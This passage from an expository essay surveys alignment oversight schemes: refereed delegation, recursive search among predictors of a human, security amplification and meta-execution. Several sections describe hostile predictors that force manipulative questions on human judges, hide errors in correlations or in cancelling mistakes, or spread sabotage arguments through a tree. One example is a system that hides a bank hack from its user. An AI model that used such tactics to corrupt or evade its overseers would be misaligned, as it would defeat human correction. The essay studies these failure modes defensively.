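Computer scientists had already proved that a similar search works for ordinary programs. In *refereed delegation of computation*, a client with a weak computer gives the same job to several powerful servers and acts as referee when their results differ. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed that the client is guaranteed the correct result if at least one server is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest.

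van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, in *VerSum*, explain how the search works. Two servers start from the same state, because that state defines the job, and they finish with different results. Somewhere in between, there must be a step that both servers begin in the same state and end in different ones. The client asks each server for its state halfway through the run. If the two states match, the client asks about the point three quarters of the way through, and if they differ, it asks about the point one quarter of the way through. It keeps halving the interval until a single step remains. One of the servers must have got this step wrong, and the client can find out which by checking that step alone.

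For a run of a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) reduces the number of rounds by comparing several points at once. If each round divides the disputed stretch into c parts, a run of t steps needs log t / log c rounds. With 100 parts, a million steps would need three rounds.

The client never has to read a server's whole memory. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the servers send hashes of their states, and the client compares them. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, computed so that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. The paper also describes Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and experiments with it on live cloud servers. In the version that *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes, the referee decides the final step from a short record of the data that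 the step used, and the referee's total effort grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In a question tree, the text of the question serves as that record, since it contains everything the human needs for the step.

Van den Hooff and colleagues' system comes closest to a question tree, because it works on programs made of functions that call other functions. Their example has three functions: F(x) = G(x) + H(x), G(x) = 2 × H(2x) and H(x) = x + 1. To compute F(5), the program calls G(5), which calls H(10), gets 11 and returns 22. The program then calls H(5), gets 6, and returns 28. Each server keeps an ordered history of these calls and returns.

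Suppose that one server records 13 for H(10), which makes G(5) equal 26 and F(5) equal 32. The two histories match for the first three records, the calls to F, G and H, and differ at the fourth, where H returns its value, so the client computes 10 + 1 itself. If the servers instead agree on 11 for H(10) but differ on G(5), the client only has to double 11, because it can use the agreed value without running H again. A function call is like a question, and its return value is like an answer. In both searches, the referee checks one small step and relies on the answers below it that both sides accept.

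Halving the interval would also shorten the search along a chain of a million people, but predictors may not be able to halve it. A server has run the whole program, so it can report the state after 500,000 steps. A predictor may have guessed the root answer without considering anything below it, so to halve the chain it would have to predict what question the 500,000th person would receive. The recursive search is slower on a chain, but it only requires predictions about questions that are already written out.

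*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) applies refereed delegation to neural network training. The protocol finds the training step where two providers diverged, then the first operation within that step where their results differ. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Even the best cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly take at least 10,000 times the computing resources needed to run the program itself.

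To make this work, Arun and colleagues had to deal with honest providers who disagree. Computers round numbers as they add them, so two machines that add the same three numbers in a different order may get slightly different totals, which the protocol would treat as a sign of dishonesty. They solved this with a software library that makes every machine do its arithmetic in the same order, which adds around 60% overhead for a language model with about a billion parameters. People can't be made consistent this way. Somebody who gets the same question twice may answer it differently, so a careful predictor could lose a dispute because the human happened to be tired. Asking several times would help, but it would require more human answers.

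Both kinds of search also fail when nobody is honest. If every provider is dishonest, the protocol of Arun and colleagues still exposes all but one of them, then accepts the last one's wrong result. A search between two bad predictors may likewise refute one without refuting the other. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* rejects the assumption of one honest party as too strong for a network where everyone acts out of self-interest. The search between predictors of a human assumes that at least one of them is good, and cannot establish this.

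With programs, the referee can always find the correct step, because the program specifies it. *Refereed Learning* (2025) is a little closer to the case of predictors. It considers a learner assessing the quality of opaque models with help from two powerful competing parties, one of them honest. Their advantage over the learner may simply be access to the correct answers. The paper finds that this help lets the learner judge the models much more accurately and with far fewer resources.

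### Learning from each disagreement

*Argument, intuition, and recursion* describes a similar search among people. Alice and Bob disagree about a complicated question, such as when advanced AI will arrive, and an observer called Judy wants to know who is right. Alice explains her view in terms of her answers to simpler subquestions. She and Bob make sure they mean the same thing by each subquestion, and they take each other's opinions into account. They then repeat the process on the subquestion where they still disagree most. They stop when they reach a claim with no significant disagreements below it, possibly because the claim is simple enough for Judy to judge directly.

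Judy's role is like the human's in the recursive search. Whenever Alice and Bob disagree, each is in effect predicting what Judy will eventually believe, and her judgement shows that at least one of them was wrong. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a similar task, in which two AI agents argue in front of a human judge.

The difference is that Judy lets whoever was wrong continue afterwards. Alice and Bob both revise their intuitions, including how far they trust each other on different kinds of question, and start again from the root. The new search may pass quickly through nearly the same disagreements, but at some point it will follow a different branch. After enough rounds, at least one of them should change their mind about the root question.

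Christiano thought this revision was necessary because Alice and Bob might disagree about an astronomical number of subquestions, with no hope of settling more than a tiny fraction of them. To show how intuition can stand in for long arguments, he gives the example of an economist who works out the effects of a steel tariff from a textbook model. After solving many such models, the economist can guess the result without calculating it, and can use those guesses to work through more complicated arguments. A predictor's answer to a question similarly replaces all the work in the tree below it.

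Suppose that, in the prime tree, B expects the human to count 2 and every odd number from 3 upwards as prime. B then wrongly includes 9, 15, 21, 25 and 27, and its answer at the root is 16. The first search ends at prefix 010, where the human looks at the numbers from 8 to 11 and counts one prime, but B predicted two.

If B corrects only this one answer, its root answer falls to 15, and it needs three more searches to correct its counts for prefixes 011, 101 and 110. If B instead works out that the human left out 9 because it is a multiple of 3, and applies that rule everywhere, it also removes 15, 21 and 27, and its root answer becomes 12. A second search then ends at prefix 110, where the human counts no primes from 24 to 27. B learns to leave out 25 as well, so two human answers have corrected five errors.

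A commenter asked how Christiano's procedure differed from the usual way of exploring a tree of arguments. Christiano replied that people usually hope to settle each disagreement and pass its logical consequences up to the root. In his procedure, a settled disagreement is also an observation, which can improve someone's judgement about questions the search never visits. For predictors, this means training on the human's answer. Training is more useful than elimination when there are only a few predictors and all are partly wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that each search permanently removes a bad predictor. A hostile predictor could accept the correction at one node and make a new error at another.

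Christiano also saw limits in the version with people. If Bob says he has seen certain evidence and Alice does not believe him, the procedure cannot settle the matter, and the outcome depends on what Judy is willing to believe. Another commenter pointed out that people often remember reaching a conclusion carefully but can no longer list the evidence for it, so they have no subquestions to offer. Others may find that a particular way of dividing a question already assumes something they reject. In HCH, this last problem has a definite answer, because the right way to divide a question is whichever way the human would divide it. If two predictors expect different subquestions, the search stops there and the human is asked.

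Christiano said he could not offer much empirical evidence that his procedure worked well, and that testing it would be a massive scientific project. He wrote that at best it would draw out the logical consequences of Judy's own beliefs and standards of evidence. The recursive search has the same limit. If the human believes that 1 is prime, the search will refute any predictor that correctly counts 11 primes.

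## Are unsafe questions unsafe wherever they are asked?

The recursive search assumes that every question in the tree is safe to ask a real person. An adversarial predictor could disagree on purpose about a text that contains a threat or a persuasive case for sabotage, so that the human has to read it.

### Asking only what comes up anyway

Jessica Taylor designed *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* to take this power away from the predictors. Her system receives a stream of questions and must answer each one before it sees the next. For every question, it follows the same rule:

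1. Compare the predictions of the predictors that have scored well so far.
2. If those predictions differ significantly, ask the human, output the human's answer, and score each predictor on how well it predicted that answer.
3. If they don't, output the shared prediction without asking the human.

Only a predictor with a good record can force a question on the human, because the system ignores disagreements from predictors with poor records. Even then, it can choose only from the questions that users ask. Taylor accepts that it could wait for a particular question, but she argues that waiting gives it little power. A question that comes up naturally is unlikely to be bad to ask, she argues, provided that the rest of the system is set up correctly. Suppose that one natural question in a billion would harm its reader. A system that answers 100,000 questions a day would receive such a question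 about once every 27 years. The predictor could make sure that the human saw it, but only after a user had asked it.

A practical drawback of the rule is that the predictors may disagree when the system cannot wait for a person. Taylor's partial solution is to guess which questions will come up, find one that the predictors disagree about, and ask it early. But searching for disagreements gives a hostile predictor some of its influence back. Taylor therefore wants a weak search, one that does not look at the predictors' internal workings or go through a huge number of possible questions. The question it finds will then have low *mutual information* with the predictors' internals, meaning that each reveals little about the other, and a hostile predictor will be unable to expose the human to a highly optimized text.

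A weak search limits how much a hostile predictor can raise the chance of a harmful question. Suppose the system draws 1,000 candidates from a realistic model of users' questions, and the predictor in effect picks the one that the human sees. No question is then more than 1,000 times as likely to reach the human as it would be in a single random draw. If one question in a billion is harmful, the risk from each search is at most one in a million. The choice among 1,000 candidates carries at most about ten bits of information, whereas a choice among 2^100 would carry 100 bits, enough to single out one particular short paragraph.

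### The same words at every node

The questions that come up naturally in a tree include every subquestion. In Christiano's tree for counting 100-bit primes, a hostile predictor can place its error under either branch at each of 100 levels, so it has about 100 bits of choice over where the search ends. Christiano's complaint about the scheme was about trees like this one.

Taylor agreed that it would be bad for a tree to contain questions that are unsafe to ask a real human, but she did not see why anyone would want such a tree. She wrote that if a question is unsafe to ask a real human, most ways of asking it within the tree seem unsafe too. She did not explain why, but two reasons follow from how HCH works.

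The human at a node is, by definition, the same person reading the same words, so a text that would persuade the real human to sabotage the system would also persuade the human at the node. A good predictor of the human's answers would therefore predict the sabotage.

A bad answer also affects other nodes. In the two-question format, the next copy reads question Z with the answer to Y attached, so a manipulative answer becomes part of the question that copy reads. Even an answer that isn't manipulative can be wrong, and the nodes above may rely on it.

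If Taylor is right, the search does not add a new safety requirement. A tree that contained unsafe questions would give unreliable answers even if nobody searched it for disagreements, so its designers would need to keep those questions out anyway.

Taylor allowed one exception, when a computer program processes the answer and no human sees it. In the prime tree, a program could do all the additions, accepting only a whole number from 0 to 4 for each three-digit prefix. This would stop a threatening message from travelling upwards, but a wrong count of 4 would still get through, and whoever received the original question would still have read it.

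Christiano retracted his complaint, but he still wanted to prepare troublesome test questions in advance, and Taylor's argument does not cover these. An unsafe question inside the tree has already damaged the tree, but an invented question may belong to no tree that anyone will use, so it would do no harm until somebody asks it. Christiano suggested making invented questions closely resemble real ones. This limits the risk in much the same way as Taylor's weak search, but it also limits which rare failures the tests could uncover.

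### Harm to the reader and harm to the answer

Taylor's claim treats "unsafe" as one property, but a question can harm its reader or get a bad answer, and either can happen without the other.

A detailed description of torture might distress a real person who still answers a question about it correctly. If a predictor answers instead, the tree gets a good answer and nobody has to read the description. (Whether a detailed simulation of the person would suffer is a separate moral question.) The question is therefore unsafe to ask a real person but does no damage in the tree, which is a counterexample to the claim that unsafe questions are unsafe wherever they are asked. But a hostile predictor could exploit such a question by answering it wrongly, because nobody could settle the dispute without distressing someone.

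A trick question has the opposite effect. It might waste only a few minutes of a real person's time, but if it reliably gets a wrong answer, it can make the root answer wrong. Asking the real human is safe but doesn't prevent this, because the search treats whatever the human says as correct.

Taylor's claim is most convincing for manipulation, which both harms the reader and corrupts the answer. Even so, manipulating a real person is worse, because they keep their changed beliefs and may act on them for years. A copy in HCH exists only to answer its question, and a predicted human does not exist at all, so manipulating either one can have effects only through the text of the answer.

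That text can still do a lot of damage. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a guide to Christiano's method of training predictors in rounds, William Saunders describes how a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat can corrupt one copy, which then tries to corrupt others. The more copies the system uses, the more likely it is that at least one becomes corrupted.

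Keeping messages short would make it harder for a harmful message to spread through the tree, but might not prevent it. One critic of HCH pointed out that the first message need not convert its reader if it leads the reader to ask questions whose answers continue the process. Another commenter doubted that a brainwashing text like the "universal answer" would spread well, since a small change could stop it from working. An idea that appeals to ordinary human nature is more robust, because people tend to restore any parts that get lost. Such ideas could spread through a tree even without an adversary.

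Consulting more copies of the same person doesn't protect against manipulation. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If copies of him lapse independently, the chance that two of three lapse on the same day is about three in a trillion, so a majority vote would almost always be safe. But an argument that reliably persuades him to sabotage the project would persuade all three.

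### Pieces too simple to be dangerous

Christiano's response to this problem is *security amplification*, which means combining copies of a person into a group that is harder to attack than the person alone. By an attack, he means a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating honestly with whoever they are talking to. He hopes to break every question into pieces too simple to be an attack, rather than trying to recognize attacks.

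Suppose every question has a level of complexity, and a group can keep splitting questions until none is above a basic level k₀. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If k_A is greater than k₀, the group can split any question complex enough to be an attack into pieces too simple to be one. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than k_A. Building a new group out of such groups should raise this minimum complexity again, and Christiano hopes that after enough rounds no feasible attack would remain.

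To define complexity, he imagines a well-meaning person who picks a question at random. If μ(Q) is the probability that they pick Q, the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q).

A question that a person would pick once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of ten bits. The person uses many strategies to pick questions, such as typing random characters or thinking of events in their life. Half the time, they think of a question, imagine answering it, and pick one of the subquestions that come up.

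Suppose that each question leads to N subquestions, and that Q₁ to Qₘ all lead to the same subquestion Q′. Then

μ(Q′) ≥ [μ(Q₁) + … + μ(Qₘ)] / 2N.

The 2 is there because the person uses this strategy half the time, and the N because they pick one subquestion out of N. So Q′ is simpler than Q₁ whenever Q₁ has less than 1/(2N) of the combined probability of the questions that lead to Q′. This means a subquestion is simpler if it is hard to tell which question it came from. For example, "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu.

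If N is 16, the subquestion has to discard about five bits of information about the original question. If 64 equally likely questions lead to it, it is at least twice as likely as any one of them, and so at least one bit simpler. If only eight questions lead to it, then under the formula it could be up to two bits more complex than they are, so splitting might not help.

Christiano measures an attacker's choice of questions in the same way, by how many random draws it would take to produce a question like the one chosen. A choice among 1,000 random questions therefore has a complexity of at most about ten bits, as in the example of Taylor's weak search. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one.

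The argument also needs simple questions to be safe. Christiano estimated that a person writing a question every 30 seconds, full time, would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce two million. He guessed that people trying to write attacks would succeed 10 to 1,000 times as often as people writing at random, which would make a year's work by ten people equivalent to testing between 20 million and two billion random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random questions would not contain an attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. He did not know where in between the attacks would begin. These are intuitions, and nobody had carried out the search.

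Saunders calculates how much a person could read under these limits. A set of 10^8 possible inputs allows about ten words of typical English or a greyscale image of six pixels, and a set of 10^30 allows about 38 words or 24 pixels. He also notes that if the set is finite, someone could in principle record the person's response to every input and replace the person with the resulting table. Anyone who doubts that a large collaboration of lookup tables could do a task should therefore also doubt that people limited to these inputs could do it.

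A small set of questions would make it much easier to catch a hostile predictor. At Christiano's rate, 500 people could answer all 10^8 questions in a year, leaving no unchecked question for a predictor to exploit, but no team could answer 10^30 questions.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, questioned how much protection human testers could provide. A *red team*, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can miss weaknesses that a more capable attacker might find, and some failures might be too subtle for a human judge to recognize. Testing every question in a small set would cover the attacks that a red team failed to think of, but it would not help if the judges could not tell that an answer was bad.

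### Understanding a sentence that nobody has read

*Meta-execution* is Christiano's procedure for keeping the pieces small. It uses the pointers of strong HCH, but hides even the system's original input behind them. The person at the top might receive the question "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?", where each colour stands for something they have not read. They can open part of it, create another copy of themselves, send a copy a message and read the reply, or give an answer. Viewing something or sending a message uses part of a fixed budget.

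Christiano illustrates the idea with someone who fails badly whenever they see the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, this person sees only "the sentence with list of words [x]". Separate copies each look at one word and answer questions about it. From their answers, the person can build up an abstract description of what the sentence claims, although no one in the group has read the phrase.

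The copies can also vary their own wording at random. An attacker then can't just send the phrase that makes the person fail, but has to create a situation in which the group is likely to produce it. This seems much harder, but the defense works only for unusual phrases. Christiano thought there would probably be no way to help if the person failed at words as common as "one more".

Hiding the words protects less against a bad argument that people find convincing, because somebody has to evaluate the argument. Christiano hoped that the group could evaluate it abstractly, by asking whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b] while looking at as little of their content as possible. Someone convinced by an argument could then review the steps by which it had convinced them.

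Christiano saw one kind of argument that might defeat security amplification. It would convince the person, then convince them again when they reviewed how they had been convinced, and so on at every further level of review. More rounds of security amplification would not make such an argument harder to find. Christiano was not sure that it should count as an attack, since the person would approve of the reasons for being convinced. But people can approve of bad reasons, and the procedure has no standard other than their approval.

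Christiano first published this proposal in 2016. He later added a note that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work".

A tree can be unsafe even if every subquestion in it is harmless. One critic pointed out that a group that can carry out any computation, as strong HCH can, might treat a malicious input as a program and run it, even though each person sees only a harmless fragment. Saunders added that giving people less information could make such inputs harder for the system to detect.

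### What a person loses by reading fragments

Splitting questions into small pieces also makes people less capable. Dai illustrates this with translation. Someone who has learned French from many examples may be able to translate a sentence without being able to explain how, and can use this knowledge only when they see the sentence. If each translator sees only a fragment, the translation gets worse. After enough splitting, the translators may be unable to use their knowledge of French at all and have to rely on a dictionary.

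Christiano accepted this loss. He planned to keep a person who could answer only the billion or so most common questions, and hoped that large groups of such people could still learn to solve hard problems. For translation, they could learn to consult human translators safely.

Dai argued that people would lose specialist skills as well as knowledge they can't put into words but need to understand a request. Someone with a shallow grasp of a language often fails to notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so a person who sees only fragments would take requests too literally without realizing it. Being helpful also requires a sense of what the user wants and cares about, and of how to keep the user in control. Dai doubted that anyone could break that judgement into ten-word questions.

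Dai did not think outside experts solved the problem. A system that learns from an expert in large pieces may corrupt the expert and then learn from the corrupted answers, while one that learns in small pieces misses the knowledge it needed the expert for. He concluded that there was no clear way for a system to learn this kind of helpfulness safely.

Christiano replied that many of the resulting mistakes would not be dangerous in the way that mattered to him. Dai had imagined a system that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence and thought a system could probably learn to avoid it. Hiding the hack to stop the user from correcting the system would be a different kind of failure. He thought a system could more plausibly avoid deliberately undermining its user than avoid every misunderstanding,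 and that the user could correct the misunderstandings later.

This reply narrows Dai's objection but does not remove it. A person who sees only ten words may take control away from the user without realizing it. Saunders became more nervous about whether Christiano's approach would work. He wrote that a system built from such small pieces would no longer learn to reason the way humans do, but would learn from reasoning that people had first made explicit.

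Christiano offered a small test, which Saunders quotes. In a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on AI debate, two players argue about what an image shows. One might say it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and defend this with simpler claims about lines and angles. If they still disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily, and took this as strong evidence that a group could classify images without anyone seeing a whole one. Three rounds played by the person who proposed the idea are weak evidence, and people may find it easier to describe the shape of a cat's ear than to explain what makes a request ambiguous.

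### Good people in a system nobody understands

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued more broadly that the tree as a whole may not be safe or well-meaning even if every person in it is. He compared it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside does not, and so could not even order the food they like in Chinese.

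Yudkowsky called Christiano's tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", made up of people who live for a day and never see the whole picture. He asked how people who start the day knowing arithmetic, and could learn algebra by the end, would invent an advanced technique for training neural networks. If the group did manage it, no individual would understand the technique well enough to judge whether it served a good purpose, so their good intentions could not influence the result.

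Christiano denied assuming that a system made of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. In his view, systems become dangerous because of particular kinds of optimization, such as a powerful search for whatever scores well by a flawed standard. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't optimize in these ways, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing dangerous optimization, and repeat. His reply answers the objection, but it does not explain how anyone would recognize dangerous optimization in a computation that no single person can follow.

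Yudkowsky also doubted that the people in the tree could withstand pressure from something smarter than them. If a much smarter process learned to win the approval of people with an IQ of 90 who had one day to think, he expected it would manipulate them, because they "are not secure systems". Christiano agreed that a group of well-meaning people could end up running a harmful process, and that his approach works only if they can gain ability without running one. He thought their real disagreement was about how far people can divide up mental work, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

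A third doubt concerns the predictors that replace the people. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, but Yudkowsky thought that only an extremely powerful and potentially dangerous AI could produce one. A less exact imitation might convince everyone who talked to it and still have any flaw that humans cannot detect. Christiano agreed that he could not rely on exact imitation, and wanted imitations that might make many mistakes but would never pursue harmful ends. He planned to get them by having more capable systems inspect weaker ones, and by developing training methods that prevent disastrous behaviour even on the worst inputs. He called both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible to solve, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

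Both sides of these disputes rely almost entirely on argument. Christiano noted that meta-execution is easy to try with people doing every step, and he spent part of one summer experimenting with it for a programming project called dwimmer. This made him significantly more optimistic about his claims, but he was ambivalent about whether the approach was a practical way to automate programming. Someone who later searched LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this discussion, found only one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in three years. Another reader suggested this might be because the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and such a bureaucracy would not necessarily behave well.

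## When a disagreement reaches the root and when it does not

The recursive search starts only if two predictors give different answers to the root question, and a predictor can be badly wrong without causing that. Suppose A is right about the whole prime tree and B makes three mistakes at the bottom. B counts 4 instead of 1 for prefix 101, 0 instead of 2 for prefix 001, and 0 instead of 1 for prefix 011, then adds everything up correctly.

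| Question | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix 001 | 2 | 0 |
| Prefix 011 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefix 101 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefix 00 | 4 | 2 |
| Prefix 01 | 2 | 1 |
| Prefix 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Prefix 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Prefix 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Root | 11 | 11 |

B is wrong at eight of the 15 nodes but gives the correct answer at the root. It counts three primes too many in one place and three too few elsewhere, so the errors cancel and the search never starts.

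The user who asked for the total still gets the right answer. But B keeps its good record, and the same three mistakes can matter when somebody asks a different question, such as whether there are more primes from 0 to 15 than from 16 to 31. The correct answer is yes, because the counts are 6 and 5, but B's answer is no because its counts are 3 and 8.

What people do with the answers they receive also affects which errors reach the root. When everyone adds, any single error changes the total. If the root question is only whether there are more than ten primes below 32, B could give 4 for prefix 101, get a total of 14 and still correctly answer yes. An undercount of one would give a total of 10 and the wrong answer. If the root question is which prime below 32 is the largest, the answer comes from prefix 111, so giving 17 instead of 19 as the largest prime with prefix 100 does not change it.

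### How many errors get through

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how these effects build up over many levels. Each question leads to b subquestions, and a changed answer to a subquestion changes the answer above it with probability p. An error d levels below the root has to get past d people, so it reaches the root with probability p^d. There are b^d questions at that level. If a fraction e of them get wrong answers, the expected number of errors that reach the root is

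e × b^d × p^d = e × (bp)^d.

Everything depends on whether bp is above or below 1. The table gives the value of (bp)^d when each question has two subquestions.

| p | bp | 10 levels | 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 83 million |
| 1 | 2 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

Suppose that one bottom-level answer in 100 million is wrong and the tree has 100 levels. The expected number of errors that reach the root is about 0.8 if p = 0.6 and practically zero if p = 0.4. The model leaves out cancellation between errors, so it is most useful when errors are so rare that two seldom reach the same question.

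People at other levels make mistakes too. If everyone errs at the same rate e and bp is less than 1, the expected number of errors that reach the root from all levels is at most e/(1 − bp). For bp = 0.8 this is 5e, so the root answer is at most about five times as likely to be wrong as a single person's step, however deep the tree is.

The drawback of this safety is that a person who ignores most changes in the answers below also ignores most of the information in them. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, proves a related result about circuits built from unreliable gates. A gate takes up to k yes-or-no inputs and produces one yes-or-no output, which random noise sometimes flips. Let c be the largest fraction of the information about an input that can survive the noise at one gate. Sun adds up the information that travels along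 every path through a circuit of depth d and finds that the sum is at most (ck)^d when ck is at least 1. If ck is 1 or less, the output carries almost no information about a problem with many inputs. For a function that depends on 1,000 inputs, the bound then implies that the circuit must be wrong at least 48% of the time on some input. The analogy with people is loose, since c measures noise and p measures how much people react to a change, but the bottom levels of a tree are also of little use if hardly any of their information reaches the top.

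The model also covers only random errors. A hostile predictor can place an error where everyone above will pass it on. Most errors about the largest prime below 32 don't change the root answer, but a single error at prefix 111 is enough to change it.

In the worst case, any wrong answer anywhere spoils the result. Christiano's example is a decision that depends on ten calls to an agent, each of which has a 1% chance of being bad. The decision is bad about 10% of the time (9.6% if the failures are independent). If ten such decisions feed into another, the chance of failure is 63%, and with a third layer it is over 99.99%. Christiano warned that repeating the process could bring the failure rate close to 1 even if it started exponentially small. With ten calls per layer, a failure rate of one in a billion reaches 63% after nine layers.

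### A large difference made of small ones

When predictors give probabilities, two of them can differ a little at a great many steps and a lot at the root.

Suppose the root question is yes-or-no, and predictor A gives yes a probability of 0.75 while predictor B gives it 0.25. Each root answer depends on 1,000 steps, and the system samples each step independently from the predicted probabilities. If A predicts every step at first and we switch the steps to B one at a time, the probability of yes falls by 0.5 in total, so at least one switch must lower it by at least 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005. Switching a step can't change the root probability by more than the difference between A's and B's predictions for that step. A and B must therefore differ by at least 0.0005 on some step, but this argument doesn't guarantee a larger difference.

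A gap that small can be very hard to detect. Suppose A gives a certain answer a probability of 50% and B gives it 50.05%. After n human answers, the observed share typically varies by about 0.5/√n by chance. Reducing this variation to half the gap between the predictors takes four million answers, or about 11,000 years at one answer a day. The number of answers grows in the same way for the KWIK learner in Taylor's *Predicting HCH using expert advice*, which gets an answer from the human when it cannot predict accurately. With K predictors, it needs roughly K/ε² answers to get within ε of the right probabilities, which is about eight million for two predictors and ε = 0.0005.

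Differences of this kind cannot add up to 0.5 at the root. Suppose A gives each of 1,000 coin flips a 50% chance of heads and B gives each 50.05%. B's expected total is only half a head higher, while chance typically moves the total by about 16. Their predictions for any root question about these flips can therefore differ by at most about 0.013.

Tiny differences add up much faster when they concern rare answers. B might give each step a 0.07% chance of a sabotaging answer that ruins the result, while A gives it no chance. Over 1,000 steps, B would then predict about a 50% chance of at least one sabotaging answer. But differences about rare answers are also easier to test. If A is right, no sabotage will appear, and about 4,300 human answers are enough to favor A over B by 20 to 1.

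Log loss gives a general version of this calculation because it adds up exactly from step to step. If A is right, B's expected extra loss on the root answer is 0.79 bits, and its expected extra loss over all 1,000 steps must be at least as large. So at some step, a human answer yields at least 0.00079 bits of evidence on average. About 5,500 such answers give odds of 20 to 1. This is far fewer than four million, but collecting them at one a day would still take 15 years, and the human would have to respond to the same text thousands of times without being influenced by earlier attempts.

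A search that ignores small differences, such as those of 0.001 or less, would fail here because it can start from a large gap at the root and find no disagreements in the questions below. A similar problem arises in AI debate, where a dishonest argument can have a flaw that neither side can locate.

### Answers that are uncertain together

So far, the predictors have disagreed about at least one step, but Taylor gives an example in which they agree about every answer and still disagree about the total. The root question asks for the sum of a human's answers to two questions, "a" and "b". The human answers either 0 to "a" and 1 to "b", or 1 to "a" and 0 to "b". The predictor cannot tell which, so its best prediction for each question gives 0 and 1 equal probability.

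The predictor's information implies that the sum is 1. But if the system samples the two answers separately, like two fair coin flips, it gets a sum of 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half of the time and 2 a quarter of the time. It is wrong half the time even though each prediction was as good as it could be. With 100 such pairs, the true sum is always 100, but the system would get that sum only about 6% of the time.

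The missing information is the *correlation* between the answers. A predictor could supply it by giving probabilities for whole sets of answers at once. Taylor considered this and found that it does not help much when some predictors are untrustworthy. A good predictor that knows the two answers always differ makes the same predictions for "a" and for "b" as one that treats the answers as separate coin flips, so no single question can show which predictor is right.

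Asking both questions would help in this case, but detecting a pattern across more answers requires asking more questions. For example, there might be 100 questions, each of which the human is equally likely to answer 0 or 1. One predictor treats the answers as independent, while another predicts that their sum is always even. Both predictors give any 99 of the answers the same probabilities as 99 independent coin flips, so asking only 99 questions gives no evidence about which predictor is right. Yet they disagree about the root question "Is the sum even?", because the first predictor gives "yes" a probability of 50% and the second gives it 100%.

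A hostile predictor can therefore change the result of a large tree without making a detectable error about any person's answer. Taylor wrote that she had "basically given up" on using untrusted advice to predict large computations made of calls to a real human, because a hostile predictor could alter the correlations in too many ways that short experiments would miss.

### A tree of clones

Taylor's way around this is to run the tree with the predictor itself at every node, instead of predicting what a tree of real copies would say. Each answer is sampled independently. She describes the result as a collaboration among "clones" of one person, each with a personality drawn from those possible under the AI's predictions.

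The clones can differ in ways that copies of a real person would not. Suppose the AI assigns a 60% chance to Bob's favorite color being blue and a 40% chance to it being green. Two real copies of Bob would name the same color, but two clones would agree only 52% of the time. Taylor thought this was odd but not a serious difficulty for most uses of HCH. If the AI knows a lot about Bob, the clones differ only slightly, and people can usually work with slightly different versions of themselves. Christiano told her he was optimistic that such trees would be useful but pessimistic about predicting HCH itself with its correlations intact.

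If two clones both answer 1 to Taylor's questions, the system has not failed, because it is not meant to imitate HCH. Each prediction only has to be good on its own, which a human can check one question at a time. The person at the root has to divide up the work in a way that does not rely on the clones sharing every opinion.

Independence is less desirable when the AI is unsure about something dangerous. Suppose it assigns a 1% chance to the human sabotaging the project. A tree of real copies would have a 99% chance of containing no saboteurs. A tree of 1,000 clones would contain ten saboteurs on average, and would almost certainly contain at least one.

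One protection is to keep the predictor from overestimating the probability of any answer, an idea Taylor credits to Christiano. For each possible answer, the system takes the lowest probability that any credible predictor gives it, then scales these minimums up so that they add to 100%. Suppose predictor A gives yes 70%, no 30% and a harmful answer 0%, while predictor B gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. The minimums are 60%, 20% and 0%, which scale to 75%, 25% and 0%, so the harmful answer is ruled out even though B gave it 20%.

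This works well over many steps if the predictors nearly agree. When no answer gets more than 1 + ε times the probability that the good predictor gives it, 1,000 steps can multiply the probability of a disastrous run by at most (1 + ε)^1,000. For ε = 0.0005 this is about 1.65, so a disaster that would happen once in a million runs with the good predictor would happen at most about 1.65 times in a million. If we knew only that each prediction was within 0.0005 of the good one instead, the chance of disaster could be as high as 39%. Taylor thought the idea seemed useful against rare bad answers, but said it did not change the nature of her analysis much.

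She later doubted even the starting assumption that the system can get close to a good prediction of each answer. The method needs a predictor that makes the best use of its evidence, and no predictor with limited computing power can. A hostile predictor could concentrate its effort on some questions and do very well on them. If the system used those questions to decide which predictors to trust, it might throw out the better ones.

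### Outvoting the errors

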